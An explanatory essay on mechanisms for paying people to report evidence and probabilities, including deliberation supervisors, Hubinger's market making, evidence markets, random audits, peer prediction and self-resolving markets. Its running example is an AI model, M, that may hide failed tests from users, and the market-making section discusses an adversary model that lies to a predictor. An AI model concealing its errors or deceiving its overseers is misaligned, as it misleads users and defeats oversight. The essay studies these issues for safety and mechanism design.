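So far, contributors have no financial reason to explain their reports. If Ana is honest and has read the earlier reports, her 0.60 already takes account of everything the supervisor knows. The supervisor therefore adopts it, and Ana expects $38.19 whether or not she explains it. An explanation would let Ben check whether his extract is the same as hers and would make the supervisor's later beliefs more accurate, but Ana would spend time on it for no extra pay.

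The supervisor therefore has to announce beforehand that a report without reasons will not change the published belief. Ana then earns nothing for reporting only 0.60. If writing up her reasons costs her $50, the sponsor also has to set b to at least $131, so that 0.382 times b covers that cost.

The announcement has to be binding. If Ana submits 0.60 without reasons and the supervisor believes her, the supervisor expects to lose money by sticking to 0.20, because a proper score rewards stating one's real belief. If Ana expects the supervisor to give in, she won't give reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with a binding commitment and a large enough b, there is an equilibrium in which all contributors give their reasons and everyone reports honestly.

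The sponsor can easily keep this commitment with an AI system, because a program can discard submissions that lack reasons before the system reads them. Srinivasan and colleagues think language models suit the role of supervisor. A model needs no payment, and it can maintain a summary of the reasons so far for newcomers to read. If one supervisor can't handle all the submissions, small groups of contributors can each have their own supervisor, which passes a combined probability and summary up to the next level.

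But their proof relies on the supervisor adopting an honest contributor's probability. A language model that reads Ana's reasons forms its own probability, and her pay depends on it. She will then write whatever brings the model closest to 0.60, so she might leave out a true detail that the model tends to misread. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so it is an open question how much of the incentive remains after this change.

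Even with an ideal supervisor, the mechanism gives a weaker incentive for honest reasons than for honest probabilities. Ana earns the same for any explanation that leads to 0.60. She could say that her extract came from a different session, and Ben, who holds the same extract, would then count his as new and push the belief to 0.90. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each contributor according to the supervisor's later scores, which get worse when false reasons mislead later contributors. For a claim like the one about M, the sponsor could more simply ask for the log file.

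### Rewarding whoever changes a prediction

Unlike the deliberation mechanism, Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* doesn't have to wait for the outcome. It rewards one AI model (the adversary) for changing what another (the predictor) expects a person to think in the end.

The name comes from an analogy with a market. Suppose the market prices a claim at 0.20 and a trader can do something that will raise its true probability to 0.60. She buys shares at 0.20, acts, and profits. If such traders are present and the price still doesn't move, they presumably have no actions left that would change the probability. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments take the place of the traders' actions, and the predictor's estimate takes the place of the price. A stable estimate should therefore be what the person would think after hearing every argument. Hubinger notes the resemblance to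 Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the scheme described earlier in which a buyer pays a fee whenever she changes her mind.

In both schemes, whoever supplies the information can gain by releasing it slowly. Hubinger proposes training an adversary that optimizes only for its reward in the current step, so that it reveals everything useful at once. He argues that most safety proposals need this kind of short-sightedness, and that checking whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans. The critic who raised the example of the hundred coins still objected that an adversary facing a perfect predictor earns nothing, so training might never settle on such a predictor.

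To deal with lies, Hubinger would let the adversary question a saved copy of its earlier self. If the adversary lied in one round, it can earn a reward in the next by exposing the lie, so the predictor should learn to disregard claims that would later be exposed. This works only if somebody can expose the lie in terms the person understands, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one. Another commenter pointed out that the first argument could persuade the person to stop reading, in which case the estimate would never change again and would look the same as one that had survived every objection.

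The person also has a harder job in this scheme than the judge has in a debate between two AI models, because the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone, while the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. For example, if the question is the sum of a thousand numbers and the judge can check only one small addition at a time, the two debaters can keep halving the list until they reach the addition they disagree about, which takes about ten steps. Without an opponent to dispute false subtotals, the person would have to check nearly a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller problems. That works for sums, where every problem breaks down into smaller ones, but on other questions two wrong answers could support each other.

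*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure by prompting one model to play both roles on questions with known answers. Qwen3 models gained 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average, depending on the benchmark. Averages for the GPT and Llama families ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger models, did worse on four of the five benchmarks.

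These results provide little evidence about whether the incentive works. Gho and colleagues compared each model's final answer with its first, so some of the gain may come from thinking for longer. They also assumed that both roles would act in good faith. They treated an estimate as settled once its last three values were within 0.2 of each other, so a belief about M would have counted as settled even while it was moving between 0.20 and 0.40, across the release cutoff of 0.25.

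*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no questions to decisions in general. Its scheme rewards each piece of information for how much it improved the decision, but calculates the improvement only at the end, using everything submitted. If Ana submits the extract and somebody then shows that the test was broken, Ana loses her reward. In equilibrium, the first contributor offers the most valuable information that nobody can profitably refute, and nobody adds to it.

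Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show how this fails when the truth is expensive to defend. Suppose Ana's extract is sound, but a cheap, misleading maintenance report seems to refute it, and only a costly rerun of the test would expose the report. If the rerun costs more than it would earn, nobody does it. Ana expects this, so she withholds the extract, and the sponsor releases M.

### Paying more for evidence by letting b fall

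Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay for evidence separately from predictions. A contributor can state a probability, submit evidence or do both. The payment is the log score with one change: the multiplier b falls as the market accepts more good evidence. If b was b₀ before Ana arrived and is b₁ afterwards, and the probabilities given to the true answer were q₀ and q₁, she receives

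b₁ ln q₁ − b₀ ln q₀.

This is the same as

b₀(ln q₁ − ln q₀) + (b₀ − b₁)(−ln q₁).

The first part is the usual payment for improving the belief, and it can be negative. The second part is never negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. If Ana's new belief is right, the first part averages b₀ times the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. The second averages the fall in b times the entropy of the new belief, which is the uncertainty that remains.

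Suppose Ana's extract lowers b from $100 to $80 and the belief rises from 0.20 to 0.60. She expects $38.19 for the change in belief and 20 × 0.673 = $13.46 for the evidence. The table compares this with submitting only one of the two:

| What Ana submits | If the audit confirms the claim | If the audit refutes the claim | Expected payment if 0.60 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability 0.60 | +$109.86 | −$69.31 | $38.19 |
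| The extract, leaving the belief at 0.20 | +$32.19 | +$4.46 | $21.10 |
| Both | +$120.08 | −$50.99 | $51.65 |

Someone who submits only evidence can't lose money, so they don't need to put down a deposit. A deposit would have kept out a contributor who had only $20. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, published by Gensyn, the company where two of the design's authors work, gives the example of a litigator who has never placed a bet. She finds a contract clause that one AI model misreads and another reads correctly, and the market pays her for it without her having to bet on which model is better.

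Submitting only the extract is safer for Ana, but the next person can then read it, move the belief to 0.60 and expect to collect the other $30.55.

When an AI system sets the belief, the belief changes as soon as the system reads the extract. The sponsor could still use the old belief to pay Ana as in the second row of the table, and keep the gains and losses from the change. Ana would then have no stake in whether the new belief was right, and the scheme would depend entirely on how the sponsor decides what counts as good evidence.

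The falling multiplier doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss. The payments still telescope, and for a claim that starts at 0.20 with b at $100, the maximum is still $160.94. When the final belief falls short of certainty, the sponsor would otherwise keep part of that maximum, and the money for evidence comes from that part. But with b at $80, later contributors earn 20% less for the same change in belief than they would have before Ana arrived.

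Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the claim, a contributor does best to submit all her evidence and her true probability. They assume she already has the evidence, so the result doesn't show that anyone will look for it. If a search takes $200 worth of Ana's time, the sponsor still needs a much larger b.

### What counts as good evidence

The separate payment could solve the problem of the test log and M's message to the user, each of which is useless without the other. Under the ordinary rule, whoever submitted first earned nothing. If accepting the log lowers b from $100 to $80, Ana earns 20 × ln 2 = $13.86 for submitting it, whatever the answer turns out to be. Ben then earns $55.45 for submitting the message, which settles the question. The total is still $69.31, but Ana now has a reason to submit first.

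Whether b falls depends on how the market measures the quality of evidence. For claims that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a language-model judge for its belief before and after it reads the submission, and using the KL divergence between the two as the measure of quality. A good judge should ignore material that is irrelevant, false or already in the record, so such material should earn nothing. But a good judge should also stay at 0.50 after reading the test log alone. The log's quality is then zero, so b doesn't fall and Ana again earns nothing.

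The same measure brings back the problem of paying for a round trip. The extract and the maintenance report that explains it away add 0 to measured quality if a contributor submits them together, but 0.717 if she submits them a day apart. Hossain and colleagues want the order and grouping of submissions to make no difference, but under this measure they do make a difference. The limit on the sponsor's loss still holds, but some of the budget goes to people who have learned to split their submissions. A judge that overreacts makes this worse, because its larger swings count as better evidence.

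Hossain and colleagues also describe the design as a market in shares that pay $1 if the claim is true. Accepting evidence makes the price more sensitive to every share, including shares that people already own. For example, if the price is 0.20 and the extract lowers b from $100 to $80, the price drops to 0.15, even though the extract supports the claim. The price recovers only when somebody reads the extract and buys shares. Ana gets $9.29 for the extract whether the audit confirms or refutes the claim.

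Because checking evidence takes time and traders won't wait, the market charges each buyer the highest cost that the unchecked evidence could lead to, then refunds the difference once the judge has finished checking.

### Letting the evidence settle the question

An evidence market can also run when no outside event will settle the question. Self-resolving markets treat a later participant's probability as the answer. Hossain and colleagues instead settle the question using the evidence people have submitted.

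Their main example compares AI models, so suppose the sponsor asks whether M or a rival is more likely to report a failed test. Each item of evidence is a coding task with a failing test, and a model passes if it tells the user about the failure. The market closes after accepting 100 items. Say the rival passes 90% of them and M passes 60%.

The rival doesn't automatically win. The market draws the winner at random, giving each alternative i a chance of

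exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/τ),

where θᵢ is the share of items that support i. This formula is called a softmax, and τ is its temperature. A low temperature gives the leader nearly all the chances, and a high one makes them nearly equal.

The lottery is meant to discourage people from withholding evidence. Someone who has bet on M would like to leave out the tasks that M fails, and if the higher score always won, a few missing items could decide a close contest. With a lottery, the missing items only change the odds a little. Hossain and colleagues prove that a person who holds m of the K items needed can shift the chances by at most m/(τK), summed over all alternatives.

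If somebody holds 5 of the 100 items and the sponsor will tolerate a shift of only 0.01, the temperature must be at least 5 / (100 × 0.01) = 5. That nearly erases the difference between the two models:

| Temperature | Largest shift from withholding 5 items | Chance that the rival wins | Chance that M wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.485 |

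At a temperature of 5, the draw is close to a coin toss. Even if the rival passed every task and M failed every one, the rival would win only 55% of the time.

At this temperature, the market in effect pays mainly for test items, and forecasting the result earns almost nothing. Someone who knew all 100 items in advance could move the belief from 0.50 to 0.515 and, with b at $100, expect to earn less than five cents. Evidence keeps its value because the result stays uncertain to the end, so a fall in b from $100 to $80 is worth about $13.86 throughout.

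The limit on withholding still allows a gain that isn't negligible. Under Hossain and colleagues' formula with b starting at $100, a person with 5 items might gain up to $4.68 on average by holding some back, though this is a worst case and the real gain is probably smaller. To guarantee that the gain stays below $1, the sponsor would need a temperature of about 21, and the rival would then win 50.4% of the time.

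More evidence is a better remedy. If the market needed 10,000 items and nobody held more than 5, a temperature of 0.05 would meet the same limit of 0.01, and the rival would win 99.8% of the time. The problem arises when someone holds a large share of the items, and before the market opens the sponsor has to guess the largest share anyone will hold.

Hossain and colleagues reply that a blunt lottery matters less than it seems, because anyone can read the result from the evidence. The rival passed 90% of the tasks and M passed 60%, whichever of them wins the draw. Gensyn calls the lottery "only the payout engine". This is a good reply to a sponsor who wants a set of test cases, but it doesn't help one who wanted a probability, because a price of 0.515 doesn't show how far apart the models are.

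The direct reading is also less protected than the lottery against withheld items. The temperature limits how much a missing item can change the draw, but withholding 5 items out of 100 can still change a model's score by up to 5 percentage points. If the company that makes M cares about the published score, a high temperature won't deter it from withholding items. Because contributors chose the tasks, a 60% score doesn't estimate how often M admits failures in ordinary use.

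Gensyn argues that outside resolution is often a matter of judgement too. In 2025, the betting site Polymarket took bets on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. The answer changed from yes to no over nine days of disputes, and holders of a cryptocurrency token decided it in a vote weighted by their holdings. An evidence market at least leaves a record that other people can inspect. Gensyn accepts that the design is unnecessary for questions that resolve soon and without controversy, and that it doesn't work for questions that nobody can break into small, checkable pieces.

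### Questions that split the field

For comparisons between AI models, Hossain and colleagues measure the quality of a test question by its discriminative score, the number of models that fail it divided by the number that pass. If every model passes, the score is zero. If none does, the formula would divide by zero, so they set the score to zero. With four models:

| Models that pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
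|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The top score goes to a question that only one model can answer. This makes sense for a buyer choosing between models, since a question that all of them pass or all of them fail doesn't show which is better.

But a question with a wrong answer key can also earn the top score. Suppose three models answer correctly but are marked wrong, and the fourth gives the same wrong answer as the key. The question earns 3, and the only model that got it wrong gains an advantage over the others in the final count.

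Honest contributors will find many such questions, because they are searching for this pattern. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that on 10 of those exactly one model agrees with the key. Suppose also that on 2% of the 980 sound questions, or about 20, exactly one model passes. About 30 questions then earn the top score, and 10 of them are wrong. The error rate rises from 2% among all the candidates to about 33% among the questions that pay best.

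### The judge and its challengers

The market relies on a language-model judge to catch these errors. The judge accepts or rejects each submission and gives its reasons. It should reject anything irrelevant, incorrect or too similar to an earlier item.

Hossain and colleagues considered having participants check each other's evidence through peer prediction, but peer prediction generally assumes that checkers have no other interest in the result. Someone who has bet on M would want to reject the tasks that M fails. Someone who plans to trade later would want to reject everything, because each accepted item lowers b, which reduces the payment for later trades.

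Participants can instead challenge the judge. For a limited period after each decision, anyone can offer to stake money on the judge being wrong. A second-price auction over the stakes selects the challenger, who must write a counter-argument. The judge then reconsiders the question using its first decision, its reasons and the counter-argument. If it changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward from trading fees. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

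Hossain and colleagues argue that a person who knows the judge has made a mistake can expect to profit from a challenge, but that depends on the size of the reward. Suppose Chloe notices a wrong answer key and must stake $50 for a chance at a $5 reward. She should challenge only if she is at least 91% sure that the judge will reverse its decision, since 50/55 is about 0.91. A larger reward would lower that threshold but also attract more frivolous challenges. People who have already bet on the result gain more from a reversal, so they will make many of the challenges, against sound questions as well as bad ones.

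No one has reported a trial of the proposal with real money, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure. They expect better models to make fewer mistakes, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already nearly exact at discounting copied reports when Shao and colleagues told them which reports were copies. An answer key based on a common misconception is harder to catch. If the judge shares the misconception, it accepts the question and rejects Chloe's correct challenge. She loses $50, and the contributor who wrote the key collects the market's highest payment for evidence.

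## Paying when the answer is seldom or never checked

An evidence market can settle a question from the items people submit, but only if the question divides into items that somebody can check. For other questions, a sponsor with money for a few audits can check claims chosen at random. If the sponsor can't afford any audits, it has to compare people's reports with each other.

### Auditing a few claims at random

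Suppose the sponsor has 100 claims like the one about M and enough money to audit ten. Once all the submissions are in, it audits ten claims chosen at random, pays ten times the usual amount on those and pays nothing on the other 90. In general, if the sponsor audits a share ε of its claims, it pays a contributor r/ε on each audited claim instead of the usual r. The expected payment is ε × r/ε = r, the same as if it audited every claim.

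The payments become much less predictable, though. Their variance is E[r²]/ε − (E[r])², so it rises quickly as ε falls. For Ana's move from 0.20 to 0.60, with b at $100 and 0.60 as the right probability:

| Share of claims audited | Payment if an audit confirms the claim | Payment if an audit refutes the claim | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$109.86 | −$69.31 | $38.19 | $88 |
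| 10% | +$1,098.61 | −$693.15 | $38.19 | $300 |
| 1% | +$10,986 | −$6,931 | $38.19 | $956 |

Ana also has to deposit the most she could lose. If the sponsor audits 10% of claims, she ties up $693 to earn an average of $38.

The sponsor doesn't have to scale up the payments to keep people honest. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper score stays proper when multiplied by a constant, and the chance of an audit multiplies the expected payment in the same way. So honesty is Ana's best strategy even if the sponsor audits 1% of claims and pays the ordinary amount. But she would then expect to earn 38 cents, which is too little to get anyone to search M's logs.

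The chance of an audit must not depend on the answer. Suppose nobody audits M, and the truth comes out by accident with probability 0.5 if M hides its mistakes and 0.1 if it doesn't. A contributor who believes there is a 60% chance that M hides its mistakes should then expect this to be true in 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 88% of the cases in which she is paid, so she does best to report 0.88 instead of 0.60. Lehmann describes an extreme case, in which a company asks its staff how likely it is to go bankrupt. Bankruptcy would wipe out their pay for the forecast, so they would all do best to say zero.

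*Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, by the research non-profit Ought, applies random checks to contributions instead of claims. In its example, someone has $100 to spend on improving a Wikipedia page and finds 500 edits at the end of the month. Some change a single character and others undo earlier work, and judging an edit properly can cost more than the edit is worth. If each edit is checked with probability ε, and a checked edit that deserves a reward of r is paid r/ε, everybody has the right incentive, but Ought concedes that the variance can be "ridiculously high". It concludes that the problem is to reduce the variance while adding as little bias as possible.

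Its main suggestion is to evaluate some contributions in depth and train a model to predict the value of the rest from signals such as the author's record and other people's ratings. The payer can look more closely where the model's predictions are uncertain and pay people whose ratings improve them.

A sponsor could combine prediction with random checks and keep the expected payment equal to a contribution's value. It would pay the predicted value f for every contribution and add (r − f)/ε for each one it checks, where r is the value the check finds and ε is the probability of a check. Suppose an edit is worth $40, the model predicts $35 and the sponsor checks one edit in ten. The contributor receives $35, or $85 if the sponsor checks the edit, for an average of $40. The standard deviation is $15, compared with $120 if the sponsor pays $400 for each checked edit and nothing for the others.

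The checks also limit how much people can gain by fooling the model. Ought warns that if long comments tend to be good and the payer rewards length, people will write long, bad comments. Under the combined formula, someone who submits a worthless edit that appears to be worth $35 has a nine-in-ten chance of earning $35 and a one-in-ten chance of being checked and owing $315. Their average gain is zero only if the sponsor can collect the $315.

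### Predicting a trusted judge

A researcher everyone trusts can take the place of the audit. In the project described in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the judge was Elizabeth Van Norstrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, plus one about the book's overall reliability, and spent three minutes on a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would draw at random to research, so they had reason to work on all of them.

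The organisers paid forecasters a base sum, plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the group's average forecast. Forecasters left comments with their sources. Van Norstrand read these while she worked, but only after the organisers had removed every prediction and opinion, so that the forecasts wouldn't influence her. She got through eight claims in six hours. When she saw the full forecasts afterwards, she didn't change any of her conclusions.

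The average forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting scored about as well as someone who gives a 70% probability to an event that happens. Van Norstrand's three-minute estimates scored about as badly as someone who gives such an event 5%, and so did a second group, recruited from a site for paid online tasks. The second group had put in less effort and had no known forecasting experience, so comparing the two groups provides little evidence about the effect of the payment.

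The scheme saved the judge's time, but when the value of everyone's time is included, a forecast from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Norstrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group would probably have been cheaper. The organisers called the project an exploration. They doubled the payments after seeing the results because the scoring had been too harsh.

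Contributors to such a scheme earn money for predicting the judge's decision, even when that decision is wrong. If a panel of reviewers tends to miss one of M's ways of hiding errors, a contributor who has found it earns the most by predicting that the panel will miss it, unless the panel will see her evidence before deciding. Van Norstrand read the forecasters' sources, so a forecaster with good evidence could expect it to influence her.

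### Paying for reports that match

When no one judges the answers, the simplest payment is a fixed reward when two people give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this method in a 2004 game in which two players labelled the same image and scored if their labels matched. A player does best to guess what most people would say. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she expects that her partner won't recognise the species.

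This is a serious problem for reviewers of M. Suppose M hides a mistake in 10% of sessions, and a reviewer who reads a session judges it correctly 80% of the time. Ana reads one and judges that M hid a mistake. Most sessions are clean, so there is only a 31% chance that she is right, and a 38% chance that Ben will report a mistake in the same session. If the sponsor pays for matching answers, she is more likely to be paid if she calls the session clean.

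Miller and colleagues' peer prediction, published in 2005, removes this temptation. The sponsor turns Ana's answer into a prediction of Ben's answer, the reference report, and scores that prediction with the log score. If Ana reports a hidden mistake, the sponsor enters a 38% probability that Ben will report one too. If she calls the session clean, it enters 22%. When Ana has seen what looks like a hidden mistake, she expects a slightly better score for reporting it (−0.67) than for calling the session clean (−0.74).

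The sponsor can calculate the 38% and the 22% only if it knows how common hidden mistakes are and how accurate the reviewers are, and the reviewers have to agree with it on both. Honest reporting is also just one of several equilibria. If every reviewer calls every session clean, each scores −0.24, while honest reviewers average −0.56.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the sponsor to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, averaged over the group, so it pays well if it is more common than people predicted. People also earn money for accurate predictions.

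If M really hid a mistake in a session, a large group of honest reviewers would predict that about 34% of them will report it, but 80% actually would. The reviewers who reported the mistake would each earn about 0.85, and those who called the session clean would each lose 1.17. When Ana sees what looks like a hidden mistake, she doesn't know whether M really hid one, but she still expects to earn 0.13 by reporting it and to lose 0.31 by calling the session clean. The original version needs a large group because the sponsor compares the predictions with the actual share of reviewers who gave each answer. Later versions work with two or three people.

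### Agreement beyond chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a simpler payment in 2013, for people who answer many similar questions. The sponsor pays for agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement between answers to different questions. Suppose that half of M's sessions under review contain a hidden mistake, and that Ana and Ben each judge a session correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. On the same session they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

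0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the sponsor compares Ana's answer on one session with Ben's answer on another, the two answers agree half the time. The expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

If both always answer "yes", they agree every time, both on the same session and across sessions, so they score 0. If only Ana does this, she agrees with Ben half the time in either comparison and also scores 0. Guessing at random scores 0 too. A sponsor who pays $20 per point therefore pays an average of $3.60 per session for careful reading and nothing for skipping it.

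More generally, the expected score is 2π(1 − π)η₁η₂, where π is the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Each reviewer's η is the rate at which they say yes when the true answer is yes, minus the rate at which they say yes when it is no. For Ana and Ben, η is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the expected score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.18. Ana's pay depends on Ben's care as well as her own. If he is right only 60% of the time, her expected score falls to 0.06. The expected score also shrinks when nearly all the questions have the same answer, which is a problem when looking for rare failures.

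The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to answer "yes" whenever M's closing message begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, which half the messages do. They then agree 100% of the time on the same session and 50% across sessions, so they score 0.50 without reading anything else, nearly three times what they earn for honest work. The same thing can happen without collusion if both rely on the same superficial cue, as two copies of one language model often would.

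Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, identify a less obvious problem. A reviewer's impression usually falls somewhere on a scale, but she has to report it as a yes or a no. In their example, impressions centre on 0, and the sponsor asks people to answer "high" if theirs is above 0.1. If the sponsor pays for matching answers, someone at 0.11 says "low", because she thinks there is only a 48% chance that another person is above 0.1. This raises the effective threshold to about 0.13, so people just above that switch to "low" too, and eventually everybody says "low" regardless of what they saw.

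Subtracting agreement across questions usually prevents this slide. But Frongillo and colleagues find that reviewers often settle on a single cutoff that depends on how their impressions are distributed, whatever cutoff the sponsor announced. A sponsor who wants a strict definition of "hiding a mistake" may therefore get answers based on a loose one. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer answers, such as low, medium and high, and converting those to yes or no afterwards.

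### Correcting for an unreliable reviewer

A sponsor can also use another person's answer as a faulty audit and correct for how often it is wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, do this for probabilities. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen Ana's extract gives a verdict on the claim about M, and that the verdict is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Write S₁ for what Ana would earn if an audit confirmed the claim and S₀ for what she would earn if it refuted the claim. The sponsor pays her

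(0.8 S₁ − 0.2 S₀) / 0.6 if the reviewer says the claim is true, and

(0.8 S₀ − 0.2 S₁) / 0.6 if the reviewer says it is false.

For the move from 0.20 to 0.60, Ana receives $169.59 if the reviewer judges the claim true and loses $129.04 if the reviewer judges it false. If the claim is true, she averages 0.8 × 169.59 − 0.2 × 129.04 = $109.86, exactly what a perfect audit would have paid her. If it is false, she loses $69.31 on average. An unreliable reviewer therefore gives her the same incentive as an audit, but her individual payments vary more.

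The sponsor still needs to know the 80% figure. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the pattern of agreement across many similar questions, assuming that people's errors are independent and that each person uses the same strategy on every question. The pattern would look the same if everyone reversed their answers, so the sponsor also needs to know whether more or less than half of the claims are true.

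On 14 sets of real forecasts, their scores matched forecasters' true accuracy better than scores from other peer prediction methods did. Lehmann objects that forecasters in tests of this kind made their predictions under other incentives, so the results can't show whether people would stay honest if the new scores determined their pay.

### What happened when people tried it

There is little direct evidence about incentives. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet, mainly because few experiments have tested them and most participants can't understand how they work.

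In the best-known failure, Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds in 2014. Players could see what each combination of answers would earn, and they soon settled on false answers that paid more. Players who received a fixed fee told the truth more often. The design made collusion easy. The experiment also didn't test whether payment makes people work harder, because players only had to report a signal they had already received.

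A recent experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues tested how payment affects effort. Participants had to identify which of two boxes was the right one, and could do dull extra tasks to draw more marbles from it. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of the tasks than those on a flat fee, though fewer than those who bet on the true answer. The extra draws made their answers more accurate. The researchers fully explained how the payments worked and didn't tell anyone that honesty was the best strategy.

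Most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum left out that explanation. Researchers just told people that truthful answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In one study, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. The hypothetical figure was 47% when people were told that honesty paid. This is evidence that people believe the promise, but it isn't always true, because honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest and the other assumptions hold.

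A 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, with 1,284 online participants, also had encouraging results. One group earned money for predicting the forecasts of a team with an excellent record. This group was about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and more accurate than people who had no incentive for accuracy. But the experts on the team weren't predicting the group's forecasts in return, so the set-up was closer to the one with Van Norstrand than to two reviewers checking each other.

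A sponsor should therefore compare any of these methods with a flat fee and a polite request. That is often enough to get a quick opinion about one session, but it is less likely to get someone to spend a day reading M's logs.

### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction in its usual form collects separate reports and leaves the sponsor to combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that does both:

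1. Contributors arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities and state a new one.
2. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability α.
3. The last report, r, takes the place of the true answer. Someone who moved the belief from q₀ to q₁ receives b[r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))].
4. The final k contributors receive a flat fee instead.

If Ana moves the belief from 0.20 to 0.60 and the market closes at 0.80, she receives 0.8 × 109.86 − 0.2 × 69.31 = $74.03. If it closes at 0.30, she owes $15.56. If later contributors are honest and take her report into account, she should expect the market to close at 0.60 on average, because nobody can predict the direction of a sound update. Her expected payment is therefore $38.19, the same as with an audit.

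The flat fee is there because people near the end could mislead the person who sets the answer. In an example from the paper, the belief starts at 0.50, and the first person's evidence justifies either 0.49 or 0.99. The second person knows almost nothing and will follow the first. If the evidence justifies 0.49 and the first person reports that, the second reports about the same, and the first person's log score against the second report is −0.69. If she reports 0.99 despite that evidence, the second person reports about 0.99 too, and her score rises to about −0.06, because two matching reports always score better when they are confident than when they are uncertain.

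For M, a contributor with no evidence could raise the belief from 0.20 to 0.99. If the next person believed her and the market then closed at 0.99, she would receive $153.96 under the formula, four times what Ana expects for a genuine extract.

Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by putting enough independent evidence between each contributor and the person who sets the answer. Later contributors add their own evidence, so the false report's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of them. The paper's formula for k depends on how informative each person's evidence is. It gives k = 23 for searches that find an extract with probability 0.6 if the claim about M is true and 0.1 if it is false. If α is 1/100, the market lasts for 100 reports on average, and each person who joins has a 79% chance of being scored instead of receiving the flat fee.

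Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium, provided that people start from the same prior and their evidence is independent given the true answer. The proof takes the evidence as given, and they leave modeling the effort of gathering it to future work. In practice, somebody has to do those 23 searches, and after about ten the belief about M will usually be close to 0 or 1, so another search earns almost nothing. People may then stop searching and repeat the current number, which removes the independent evidence that was supposed to keep earlier contributors honest.

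Repeating the current number is also an equilibrium. If everyone does it from the start, nobody after the first contributor earns anything, so it pays less than honesty. If each report were instead scored against the one a fixed, even number of steps later, people could alternate between 0 and 1 and each collect an unlimited payment. This is one reason to score everyone against a single closing report.

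Lehmann thinks the word "market" is misleading here, because each person is predicting a later person's report. He is more sceptical of a simpler design in which people trade an asset that pays its own closing price. He calls that a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the asset a value.

Two experiments with self-resolving markets gave mixed results. In a 2020 experiment, people predicted the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But the participants traded with play money, and very few passed a test on the rules. In a 2012 study with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

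Random audits would give such a market an outside check. Suppose a rumour has pushed the belief about M to 0.99, everyone expects it to stay there, and Chloe knows that 0.20 is right. If she corrects it and the market still closes at 0.99, she owes $153.96. If an audit settles the claim, she expects to earn $318.57. With ordinary payments, the sponsor would have to audit about a third of its claims to make the correction worthwhile. If it audits 5% and multiplies payments on audited claims by 20, she expects to earn 318.57 − 0.95 × 153.96, or about $172. However, she would need a very large deposit and would still lose money 96% of the time, because she loses whenever there is no audit and in the one audit in five that confirms the claim.

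### An AI system as the reference

If an AI system sets the final answer, its information may not be independent of the person being paid, as the theory requires. A sponsor might still prefer this arrangement because the system can read every submission, and the theory also requires a reference with more information than any contributor. But if Ana's extract is the last submission about M, the system's closing belief is the one her extract produced. The formula then gives her the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one, so she is paid for the shift alone. If the system overreacts and goes to 0.90, she earns $114.57 instead of $38.19.

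Hiding Ana's extract from the system while it sets the answer creates the opposite problem. Suppose the system has read only one other search, independent of hers. Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that this search found an extract, which would put the system's answer at 0.60, and a 60% chance that it found nothing, which would put the answer at 0.10. She therefore expects an average answer of 0.30 and a loss of $15.56 if she submits genuine evidence, so she withholds it. If the system has read three other searches, the average rises to 0.41 and she expects to earn about $5, still far less than she would get from an audit.

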